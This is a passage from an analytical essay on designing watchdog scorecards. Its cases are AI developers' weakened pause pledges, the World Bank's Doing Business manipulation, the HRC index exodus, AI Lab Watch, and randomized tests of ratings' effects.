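The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell have modelled how scrutiny can make a company disclose less. A simplified version has four steps:

1. A company has one environmental success and one failure, and the public doesn't know about either.
2. The company can publish both, publish only the success, or publish nothing.
3. Activists may investigate, and they punish a company that boasted about its success and hid its failure.
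4. They have less to punish if the company published nothing, because it didn't boast.

Suppose a company gains 5 points by publishing a success, loses 8 by admitting a failure, and loses 10 if activists catch it publishing the success while hiding the failure. Publishing both leaves the company at minus 3, and publishing nothing leaves it at zero. If activists catch one company in five, publishing only the success gains 3 points on average (5 minus 2), so the company does that. If they catch three in five, it loses 1 point on average (5 minus 6), so the company publishes nothing. The extra scrutiny prevents a misleading boast, but the public also loses true information about the success.

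If the company lost only 3 points for admitting the failure, publishing both would be worth 2 points, and the company would do that instead. A watchdog can therefore encourage disclosure by deducting fewer points for admitted failures. It can also penalize silence, as Ranking Digital Rights does by giving no points to a company that discloses nothing.

The climate data fit this model in part. Jiang and colleagues found that 35% of targets in the European Union disappeared, compared with 22% in the United States, and that disappearances were more common in countries that require environmental disclosure. Companies under pressure to meet a target may prefer to drop it quietly, or companies elsewhere may have reported successes they hadn't achieved. But fewer targets disappeared in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions got more media coverage, perhaps because companies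 are less inclined to drop a target quietly if they think somebody will notice.

### Leaving the Corporate Equality Index

The Human Rights Campaign, an American LGBTQ rights group, has graded companies on their workplace policies since 2002. Fortune (2024) reports that 13 companies got a perfect score in 2002 and 545 did in 2023, even though the requirements had grown. Companies including Ford, Harley-Davidson and Lowe's pulled back in 2024 amid a conservative backlash.

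The larger drop came in the 2026 edition, when the number of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) taking part fell 65%, from 377 to 131. Dustin DeVito of 1792 Exchange, a conservative watchdog that campaigns against corporate involvement in such causes, told Fox News (2026) that participation had levelled off in 2025 before it "plummeted".

The Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* (2026) compares the index to a "protection racket" and argues that companies took part to avoid public shaming and pressure from activist investors. The description is hostile, but most scorecards do rely on this kind of pressure. By 2026 companies also faced pressure from the other side. According to Hotspots Magazine (2026), the Human Rights Campaign noted that many of the companies that left hold federal contracts. A contractor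 that wants to keep its business with an administration hostile to diversity programmes has a reason to avoid the index, even if its managers support the index's aims.

The index's headline figures don't show most of this. Total participation stayed at about 1,450 companies (Parisi, 2026), so smaller or privately held companies must have replaced most of those that left. Todd reports 534 top scores, close to the 2023 figure, in *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment*. Among Fortune 500 companies, 108 got a perfect score, which is 82% of those still taking part but only 29% of the number that took part a year earlier.

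Leaving an index doesn't prove that a company has dropped its policies. The Human Rights Campaign found no decline in any of the practices it measures, and many companies may have kept their policies and just stopped advertising them. But it is hard to tell whether a company has changed once it stops answering questions, so the finding is stronger evidence about the companies that stayed than about those that left.

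Colleges can't leave FIRE's list this way, because FIRE grades their published rules. A watchdog that relies on a questionnaire can keep each departed company in the table, with its last score, the date of that score and the words "stopped reporting". It can then grade whatever the company still publishes. To show a trend, it should follow a fixed group, such as the 377 companies from 2025, because otherwise new participants will make the departures hard to see.

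### From pausing alone to pausing if others do

Several AI developers once promised to stop developing or releasing models if the risks exceeded what their safeguards could handle. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the old and new wording and concludes that four companies have weakened or voided these pledges.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
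| Anthropic | 2023: pause scaling or delay release whenever its safety procedures can't keep up | February 2026: delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI | 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | April 2025: halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
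| Google DeepMind | May 2024: it "would put on hold" further deployment or development | February 2025: its response "may involve" a hold. September 2025: no such commitment |
| Meta | "Stop" at critical risk and "do not release" at high risk | April 2026: "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations" |

The new texts still set some limits. OpenAI can relax its requirements only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it acknowledges the change publicly. A grader could at least check for the acknowledgement. But OpenAI promises to halt development only until it has specified the safeguards, so on a literal reading it could resume before they work.

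Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists conditions that a model has to meet before the company considers it acceptable for further development or release. These conditions may not stop work on a model that fails them, although a reader could infer that they would. One consideration is whether equally capable models with few safeguards are publicly available. If they are, Google DeepMind would probably judge that its own release adds little risk. For models that people could misuse, the test of deployment safeguards applies only to external release, not to further development.

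The index quotes only one of the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all the competitors with such models had contained the risk, until its own protections were as good as theirs. A watchdog that criticises a revised promise should quote all of it, because the company will notice an omission.

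The full text still contains no promise to delay in what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that does not oblige it to pause. The new promise is also harder to grade, since it depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors' unreleased models.

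#### The companies' reasons

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

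Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its capability thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety. Finally, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company says it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

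The ambiguity was real. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. This supports Anthropic's explanation. It also means the company changed the rules when it was close to having to apply them, which is when critics are most likely to suspect its motives.

#### The critics' answer

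The index's reviewers argue that if every developer makes its safeguards depend on its competitors, all of them will race to the bottom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

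The argument against pausing alone is strongest when the developer is behind or level with its competitors, since the others would carry on. It is weaker for the leader, because a pause would slow the most advanced work, and Anthropic accepts this by making an exception for a significant lead. The main disagreement is therefore about close races. Anthropic thinks a pause would sacrifice its influence for little benefit. Its critics can reply that companies are also most tempted to skip safety work in a close race, so a promise that lapses then is of little use.

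One company's influence on the others also matters. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. If one developer's strong promise encouraged others to follow, a weaker one could lead them to weaken theirs. But one reviewer goes too far in blaming Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". OpenAI had already made its requirements conditional in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had dropped its commitment by that September. Only Meta's change came after Anthropic's. The reviewers were also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them have serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on it.

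If a pause works only when everyone joins, the companies could promise to join one. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute objects that none of them has specified what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A watchdog could ask each company those three questions and publish the answers.

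A company can also pause after weakening its promise to do so. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because the model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also paused about two weeks of training and began rewriting its framework. A scorecard should credit the pause as conduct but still record the weaker wording, because the next chief executive may rely on it.

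### Keeping every version

Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare old and new promises by keeping dated copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy, several with a redline showing changes from the previous version. The policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, so an annual review would have missed most of the revisions.

The largest change is the hardest to trace. Anthropic's archive has redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which doesn't use the word "pause", although the policy itself discusses pausing. A reader who wanted to know what had happened to the 2023 promise would have had to compare the old and new versions of the policy.

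Anthropic keeps a better record of its newer safety goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal it has completed or significantly changed. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for testing its own safeguards, with a target date of January 1, 2027, and recorded it as completed on October 6. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic grades itself on them, so an outsider still has to check the evidence.

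Software can do the routine comparison when a company keeps no archive of its policies. ConductAtlas (2026) saves copies of policy pages with the date, time and a hash, which is a code calculated from the text that helps show whether anyone has altered the copy. In August it detected a change to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only the featured article had changed. Someone still has to read the differences and decide which matter.

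### How to score a change

A scorecard should record a withdrawal separately, with the date and the old and new wording. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has marked lapsed commitments as removed on its public list, so readers can tell a company that gave up from one that never committed. The scorecard should also distinguish "withdrawn" from "broken", because a company that drops a promise before it is due hasn't failed to carry it out, though it has let down anyone who relied on it.

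The climate results suggest that a company should never score better by staying silent than by admitting a failure. A watchdog should therefore deduct at least as many points for a promise that disappears as for one the company admits it missed. If the company openly withdraws a promise and explains why, it should lose fewer points than if the promise had disappeared, but still score lower than if it had kept the promise.

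A watchdog can also grade an institution against both its current promises and the strongest promises it has published. The company in the opening example would then have two scores, 100% against its current promises and 60% against its strongest. Publishing both scores is fairer than publishing only the 60%, since circumstances change.

Companies will make only modest promises if one bold promise can lower their score forever. The watchdog can limit this by giving credit for each year the stronger promise was in force and the company kept it, and by removing a withdrawn promise from the score after a fixed period, perhaps three years. The withdrawn promise should stay in the public record, and companies that never made the promise should still appear as "no promise".

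Many revisions strengthen some parts of a document and weaken others, so graders should compare them clause by clause:

- Meta dropped its stop rule in the same revision that added loss of control as a risk.
- Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds the new section on governance thin.
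- *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 revision, praises its clearer thinking about tests and safeguards but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) adds that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. (Manipulation returned a year later in the framework that OpenAI wrote for California's SB 53.)

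A single mark for "stronger" or "weaker" would lose all of this.

### When a revision is honest learning

Some changes to a promise are justified. In October 2024, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A large enough increase in the computing power behind a model would still trigger new tests.

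Anthropic's May 2025 revision of a security standard is harder to judge. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it put the standard into practice and had to meet it.

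Before deciding how to respond, the watchdog should write to the institution to ask why it made the change and what evidence would lead it to restore the old promise, then publish the reply or report that none came. SB 53 already requires large AI developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. The rubric can then include a few questions that graders can answer from documents, as the table does for three of the cases.

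| Question | Anthropic's test interval (2024) | Anthropic's pause promise (2026) | Finnair's 2020 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it announce the change before it had to keep the promise? | No, after a short lapse | Yes, but with a model near a threshold | No |
| Did it identify the old promise and admit the change? | Yes | Partly, since the announcement left out the word "pause" | No |
| Can outsiders check its reasons? | Partly | Partly, since the effect of pausing alone is a prediction | It gave none in its financial statements |
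| Does something else now guard against the same harm? | Yes, tests triggered by computing power | Partly, through regular risk reports and some outside review | Later targets |

Elster's signs of a genuine change of mind suggest also asking whether any part of the revision goes against the institution's own interest. OpenAI's August rewrite came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. A company that only wanted looser rules would have had no reason to take on that extra computing. The monitoring doesn't excuse every other change in the document, but it is better evidence of good faith than an explanation that requires no sacrifice.

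The answers can determine how many points the institution loses. If most are yes, the grader can record the change as a revision and stop grading against the old version. If most are no, the grader should keep grading against the old promise. Anthropic's pause promise falls between these two cases, so a fair scorecard would give the company credit for explaining itself and keep the 2023 wording in the table.

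## Keeping a scorecard accurate, independent and funded

A watchdog can't force anyone to accept its grades, so the grades have influence only as long as readers trust them. Its published method is itself a stated commitment, and an institution with a bad grade has good reason to look for places where the watchdog departed from it. Changing one grade as a favour can discredit all the others, because readers can't tell whether those were changed too.

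### The rise and end of "Doing Business"

The World Bank lost this trust with Doing Business, a yearly ranking, published separately from 2004, of countries by how their regulations affected small and medium-sized domestic firms. The ranking used an outside standard rather than governments' own promises, but a watchdog that scores institutions against their own commitments could fail in the same ways.

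*Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an external review commissioned by the World Bank, reports that the ranking made front pages and featured in national election campaigns. World Bank evaluators counted 681 lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used the indicators as a justification, an objective or a way to monitor progress, or that were meant to inform them.

To improve their scores, some governments made useful reforms, while others changed minor technical rules that could raise their rank with little effort. Some rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index, which gave higher scores for less regulation. The scores also mostly described a hypothetical firm that obeyed every written rule, including rules that real firms ignored, so a government could improve its score without making business any easier. The Bank cited research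 in support of nine of its 11 indicators, but only one of the papers tested whether a change in the indicator was associated with an improvement in the economy.

#### How China kept its rank

In October 2017, the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China.

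The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the Bank's board. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked staff to try counting only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have raised other countries too. The team's leaders then looked for items in China's data that someone could reasonably question, and changed three. China's score rose by less than one point, and the country ranked 78th again.

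The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. Georgieva denied asking her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking, to get involved, but the investigators found the staff's account more credible.

This manipulation was worthwhile because the Bank ranked countries. If it had published only scores, a change of less than a point would hardly have mattered. The manipulation was also easy to hide because scoring involved close judgement calls. One of the three changes, for example, gave China more credit for a law on which experts already disagreed.

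By the 2020 edition, Djankov ran the department that produced the ranking. According to Machen and colleagues, he had staff find a way to move Saudi Arabia ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries. He also refused Azerbaijan credit for three reforms that the team had verified, because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data. He brought forward a change to the indicator on minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

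Djankov maintained that the new method was more accurate, and the Bank's managers later called it technically sound. Changing the ranking this way was still improper, because he knew who would lose when he chose the date. Staff told the investigators that he had broken the Bank's policy on announcing changes in advance, but none of them could produce a written rule.

#### Why the checks failed

The Bank already required three levels of staff to approve the data for each country and indicator. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that staff had skipped or failed to record 37% of these reviews in the main round for the 2018 edition. The share was only 0.05% for the 2020 edition, so the review records were nearly complete for the edition with the Saudi and Azerbaijani changes.

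Those changes came after the team had circulated its draft within the Bank. Over three editions, staff made 112 changes at that stage, all without documented approval from managers outside the team. The nine that lacked an adequate written reason were the ones staff eventually reported as irregular. Five of the nine had passed all three levels of review. Reviewers can't provide much protection if they work for the person who wants the change. Of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so.

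Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. That December it published corrections for four countries. WilmerHale's report is dated September 15, 2021, and the World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business the next day.

Alfaro and colleagues had recommended keeping the data but dropping the overall ranking, as an earlier panel had advised in 2013. They also wanted the Bank to survey real firms and to measure how governments help business, such as by providing roads and electricity. Two months after the closure, the Bank was planning to launch a replacement in about two years, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021). The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024. It covers public services as well as regulations, adds data from surveys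 of firms, and has no overall country ranking.

### Working rules

The table lists six rules that would have made the manipulation harder to carry out or easier to detect.

| Rule | What the watchdog does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method | Releases the rubric and the evidence for each score | Unwritten rules that a manager can invent or ignore |
| Offer a right of reply | Sends each institution its own draft scores before release | Factual errors, and complaints of an ambush |
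| Keep a corrections log | Lists every change after release, with the date, the reason and both scores | Quiet favours |
| Keep criteria stable | Announces changes one edition ahead and marks the break in every trend | Changes aimed at one institution |
| Use two graders | Has them score separately, then reports how often they agreed | One person's bias or carelessness |
| Take no money from those it rates | Refuses fees, grants and paid advice work | Grades for sale |

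Institutions can use the right of reply to lobby for better scores. The watchdog should therefore send an institution its scores and the evidence for them, but not its rank. An institution that knows it is one point behind a rival will argue about whichever point is easiest to dispute. Machen and colleagues similarly recommended that nobody outside the Doing Business team see the rankings until the report was final. The watchdog should also accept only corrections that come with evidence, and publish a list of the scores it changed as a result.

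Two graders help only if neither can overrule the other and neither knows which result the director would like. The watchdog should publish how often its graders agree. Wang and colleagues' graders agreed about three-quarters of the time. A third person can settle disagreements and record the reason.

A watchdog sometimes has to change its criteria. Doing Business revised its indicator on taxes nine times, and some of those revisions answered fair criticism. If the watchdog also scores the old evidence under the new criteria, readers can tell how much of a drop in score came from the institution and how much from stricter criteria. This extra work is needed only in years when the criteria change.

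A corrections log that is still empty after five years is more suspicious than a long one, though a watchdog may worry that a long log will make it look careless. Even after closing Doing Business, the World Bank kept its reviews online with a corrected set of the historical data, so researchers who had used the old figures could redo their work.

### Selling advice to the institutions a watchdog rates

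The World Bank also sold advice to the governments it ranked. Middle- and high-income countries could pay for Reimbursable Advisory Services, and some of these projects dealt with the conditions that Doing Business measured. After the trouble over its 2018 ranking, China worked with the Bank on a series of advisory projects to improve its results. Saudi Arabia had large contracts as well. In January 2019, Djankov predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring the country significant gains in Doing Business, and later that year he oversaw the ranking that would test his prediction.

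Machen and colleagues describe an impression of "pay-to-play", though they did not find that any country had bought a rank. They also describe a more general problem, which is that the Bank wanted proof that its advice worked and a better rank looked like proof. Ranking staff said that colleagues who advised governments had lobbied them. The Bank had stopped its ranking staff from giving such advice, but several employees told the investigators that conflicts of interest were impossible to avoid. The external panel, quoted by NDTV, concluded that the Bank should not score countries while "accepting payment to coach countries on how to improve their scores".

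A watchdog can still explain its grades. FIRE avoids the financial motive by advising universities for free. Publishing the advice is even safer, because every institution gets the same help and outsiders can check whether the watchdog graded its own suggestions leniently.

Donors can create similar conflicts. A foundation may hold shares in a company on the scorecard, or its founder may have invested in a rival. A watchdog that refused every such donor might have no funding, particularly in AI, where many people who care about the subject have ties to the companies. It should at least publish each donor's name and contribution, bar donors from seeing drafts, and avoid depending on any one donor for most of its income. Staff should disclose their shares and recent employers, and nobody should grade a company in which they have a financial interest.

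### AI Lab Watch

A watchdog can also fail because the person running it stops. On April 30, 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI developers on their efforts to prevent extreme risks. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person, although a friend did most of the web development. He asked readers to help him find an institution to host it.

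In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had wanted public attention but had realised weeks earlier that he wasn't on track to get it. He had launched the project without a clear goal, largely to learn from feedback whether to continue. He thought a scorecard that could attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts as graders and criteria that more people accepted. He expected someone else to build one soon.

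Readers questioned the security scores. One thought Google, with its much longer experience, protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said the quality of a company's security was hard to capture with objective criteria and public information. Other readers objected that the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general, but its criteria gave too much weight to AI systems escaping human control.

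#### The rebuilt scorecard

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with one he had rewritten from scratch. In the announcement, he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies on the scorecard, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another reader called the percentages silly and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

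The front page should have answered that question. The site's introduction did warn that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman wrote there that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. But the site gave Google DeepMind 5% and Anthropic 3% for protecting their models and code from theft, a much finer distinction than judgment calls can support. Broad bands would still have shown that every company was near the bottom. One of the site's designers made a good case that some kind of score helps readers find the interesting parts of a very long text.

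#### The end of maintenance

According to a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. That was about 17 months after the launch and four months after the rebuild. The notice gives no reason, and his last newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), doesn't mention stopping. Reletter's directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*, shows no new issue nine months later.

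His comments from 2024 suggest possible reasons. He was spending most of his time on the project, mentioned that improving it kept him from other work, and said he would decide based on feedback whether to continue or mostly drop it. He had also expected someone better placed to publish a scorecard, and by 2025 the Future of Life Institute was publishing one. But he made those comments more than a year before he stopped, so they don't establish why he did.

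The lapse mattered more as the companies changed. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% and OpenAI 32% for sharing information about risks. A year later, Axios reported that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh in the AI Safety Index, with a failing grade, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The two scorecards used different criteria, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Readers who relied on the frozen site would also have missed that Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises in 2026.

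When a scorecard lapses, companies also learn that they can outlast the scrutiny, and a newcomer has to rebuild the archive and the contacts. Stein-Perlman limited the harm by posting a clear notice, which many people who abandon websites never do. A watchdog can go further by putting a "last checked" date beside every score and by giving a second organisation a copy of its documents and grading notes before it needs a successor.

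### What a yearly scorecard needs

The number of scores largely determines how many staff a scorecard needs. Doing Business had about 60 staff and consultants to process roughly 490,000 data points a year, and Ranking Digital Rights used more than 30 researchers for its 2020 edition. A scorecard of AI companies can be much smaller. The table gives rough estimates for a hypothetical scorecard that grades 15 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 450 scores. The estimates are based on eight-hour working days.

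| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Save the companies' documents and update the rubric | 20 |
| First grader, at 20 minutes a score | 19 |
| Second grader, at the same speed | 19 |
| Settle about 110 disagreements, at half an hour each | 7 |
| Send drafts to the companies and deal with their replies | 30 |
| Legal review | 5 |
| Write and publish the report | 30 |
| Record corrections and changed promises through the year | 45 |
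| Raise money and run the organisation | 45 |
| **Total** | **220** |

This adds up to about one full-time job, but one person can't do it all, because the scorecard needs two graders and someone to settle their disagreements. If a year of work costs $120,000 including overheads, and the lawyer and website cost another $30,000, the yearly budget is about $150,000. Grading takes only a fifth of the time, so a founder who budgets for research alone will probably run out of money while answering companies' complaints.

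More indicators would change this quickly. With 300 indicators instead of 30, the two graders would need about 375 days between them.

A watchdog should ideally have money for three editions before it publishes the first, because repeated comparison is what worries institutions. A host organisation can help with salaries and legal cover, but the arrangement may not be permanent. Ranking Digital Rights, for example, has moved twice since 2024. Someone working alone could choose a smaller task, such as checking whether six companies met the five White House deadlines. That requires only 30 scores, a friend could independently grade the same items in a day or two, and the result would be useful even without a second edition.

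## Testing whether the watchdog caused the change

Watchdogs tend to take credit for every improvement that follows a rating, but some improvements may have other causes. In China, the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a nonprofit, scores city governments on whether they publish the pollution records that national rules require. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score of the cities IPE first rated rose from 31 out of 100 in 2008 to 57 in 2019. But the national government had already named those cities as priorities for pollution control and given them their own targets and resources, so the trend alone can't show how much of the 26-point rise came from the ratings. The same difficulty applies to the 20-year fall in FIRE's red-light ratings and to Ranking Digital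 Rights' counts of improved companies.

### Rival explanations

The table lists the main rivals and the evidence that would help to separate each from the effect of a rating.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A new law | Everyone the law covers changes at about the same time | Unrated institutions under the law, and rated ones outside it |
| A lawsuit or scandal | Changes follow the event and concern its subject | Dates, and items unrelated to the event |
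| A general trend | Unrated institutions improve too | A similar group that nobody rated |
| Recovery from an unusually bad score | The worst scorers improve most, even if nobody criticises them | Institutions with equally bad scores that the watchdog kept private |
| A change in the grading | Scores rise although the documents stay the same | Old and new documents scored under one rubric |

Recovery from an unluckily low score is the easiest explanation to overlook. Suppose each city usually deserves 40 points, but its score can move ten points either way by luck, perhaps because a web page was offline when the graders looked. A watchdog that criticises only the cities that scored 30 will see most of their scores rise the next year, even if none of them read its report.

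Comparing rated institutions with unrated ones accounts for several of these rival explanations at once, because a new law, a trend or a lucky year should affect both groups. But the groups have to be alike to begin with, and watchdogs usually choose to rate the largest or worst institutions. Choosing at random which institutions to rate solves this, because the rating is then the only systematic difference between the groups.

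### A Chinese watchdog with a control group

*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) describes such an experiment, run with IPE. The researchers scored 50 previously unrated cities using records from 2014, paired cities with similar scores, and picked one from each pair at random. IPE published the scores of those 25 cities, and the researchers sent each city's environmental bureau a report and phoned a week later to make sure it had arrived. The other 25 cities never learned that they had been scored.

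The researchers scored all 50 cities again in each of the next two years. The six graders didn't know which cities were in which group. IPE changed its rubric during the experiment, but the researchers kept using the old version, so the rubric change can't explain the result. They had registered their analysis plan before assigning the cities to groups, which limited their freedom to pick whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

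#### The calculation

| Average score out of 100 | Rated cities | Unrated cities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ratings | 39.92 | 39.80 | 0.12 |
| First year | 48.83 | 41.46 | 7.37 |
| **Rise by the first year** | 8.91 | 1.66 | **7.25** |
| Second year | 53.37 | 46.34 | 7.03 |
| **Rise by the second year** | 13.45 | 6.54 | **6.91** |

The effect of the rating is the rise in the rated cities minus the rise in the unrated ones. Anderson and colleagues estimate it at 7.26 points in the first year and 6.92 in the second, with any small mismatch in the subtraction due to rounding. Without the unrated cities for comparison, IPE could have claimed credit for the full 13.45-point rise after two years, about twice the estimated effect. The researchers attribute the rest of the rise to pressure from the central government on both groups.

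The researchers tested whether chance could have produced the gap by repeating the random draw many times on a computer, assuming the rating had no effect. A gap as large as the real one appeared in about 1% of draws for the first year and 6% for the second. These figures seem to count only gaps in favour of the rated cities, because the same tables give values close to 100% for results in the opposite direction. Counting large gaps in either direction would roughly double the figures, to 2% and 12%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the evidence is good for the first year and only suggestive for the second.

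If the gaps due to chance follow a bell curve, the same percentages imply that the true effect probably lies roughly between 1 and 13 points in the first year and between minus 2 and 16 in the second. The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that the rating helped at first, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

For a city that started at 40, the best guess is a score of about 49 after a year with a rating and between 41 and 42 without one. The rating therefore added about seven points, roughly a third of the 20 points the city needed to reach 60, the score for fully complying with the national rules. A city could also gain seven points by going from publishing nothing about how it handled residents' complaints to publishing everything the rubric asks for. The effect of the rating is an average, so some cities may have gained 15 points and others none.

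#### Why the cities responded

The researchers think the rating worked mainly by making it easier for the central government to catch cities that broke the rules. They found little sign in social media posts, news stories or interviews that it worked by making residents angry. However, their appendix prints identical figures for posts and for news stories, so one of the two tables must be wrong, which weakens this evidence.

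In their model, the chance that a city breaks a rule is c/(eδ), where c is the central government's cost of checking the city, δ is the public discontent that the violation causes, and e is the share of that discontent the government can undo by catching the city. If c is 0.2, e is 0.5 and δ is 1, the city breaks the rule 40% of the time. If a watchdog does half the checking for free, c falls to 0.1 and the chance falls to 20%. The model applies only where the punishment exceeds what the city gains by disobeying.

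The researchers also interviewed ten officials in rated cities and ten in unrated cities. All 20 said higher levels of government were telling them to publish more. Only five officials in rated cities and three in unrated cities had heard of the index, though three in rated cities said they had used IPE's report to improve. If the researchers had relied on interviews alone, they might have concluded that the rating hardly mattered.

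The researchers chose cities they expected to respond well, so ratings might have less effect elsewhere. But rating one city also seems to have improved others in the same province, perhaps because provincial officials put pressure on all of them. That would have raised the scores of some unrated cities and made the effect of ratings look smaller than it was. The size of this spillover is very uncertain because the estimate comes from only 23 cities.

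#### From published records to cleaner air

The index grades what cities publish, so a city's score could rise without its pollution falling. Liu and colleagues followed the same 50 cities until 2020. Fine-particle pollution was 9.6% lower in the rated cities than it would have been without the ratings. Satellite data supported the finding, so tampering with air monitors is unlikely to explain it. Factories in the rated cities also broke emissions limits on about 37% fewer days, though that estimate is imprecise.

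The ratings probably led officials to enforce the rules more strictly. City governments in the rated group carried out 90% more inspections than those in the comparison group. But the inspection records begin in 2017, two years after the first ratings, so the researchers couldn't check whether the groups had been alike beforehand. Violations fell mainly at the factories that had broken the limits most often. Few watchdogs have evidence linking their scores to conduct several years later.

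Publicity can matter even without public anger. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2022), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned Chinese companies that had violated pollution standards to either public complaints on social media or private complaints. The public complaints reduced violations substantially, while the private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to the public complaints. A watchdog that complains only in private may therefore give up much of its influence, at least where an official can act on its findings.

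### Warning politicians that someone is checking

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether a reminder of scrutiny is enough to change behaviour. In the months before the 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups. One group received three letters about the damage that a bad rating from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, could do to their reputations and chances of re-election. Another received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing. The neutral letters, included to check whether people behave better simply because they know they are being studied, made no detectable difference.

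| Outcome | Warned | Not warned | Chance of so large a fall if the letters did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad PolitiFact rating | 1.0% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy questioned in the press | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
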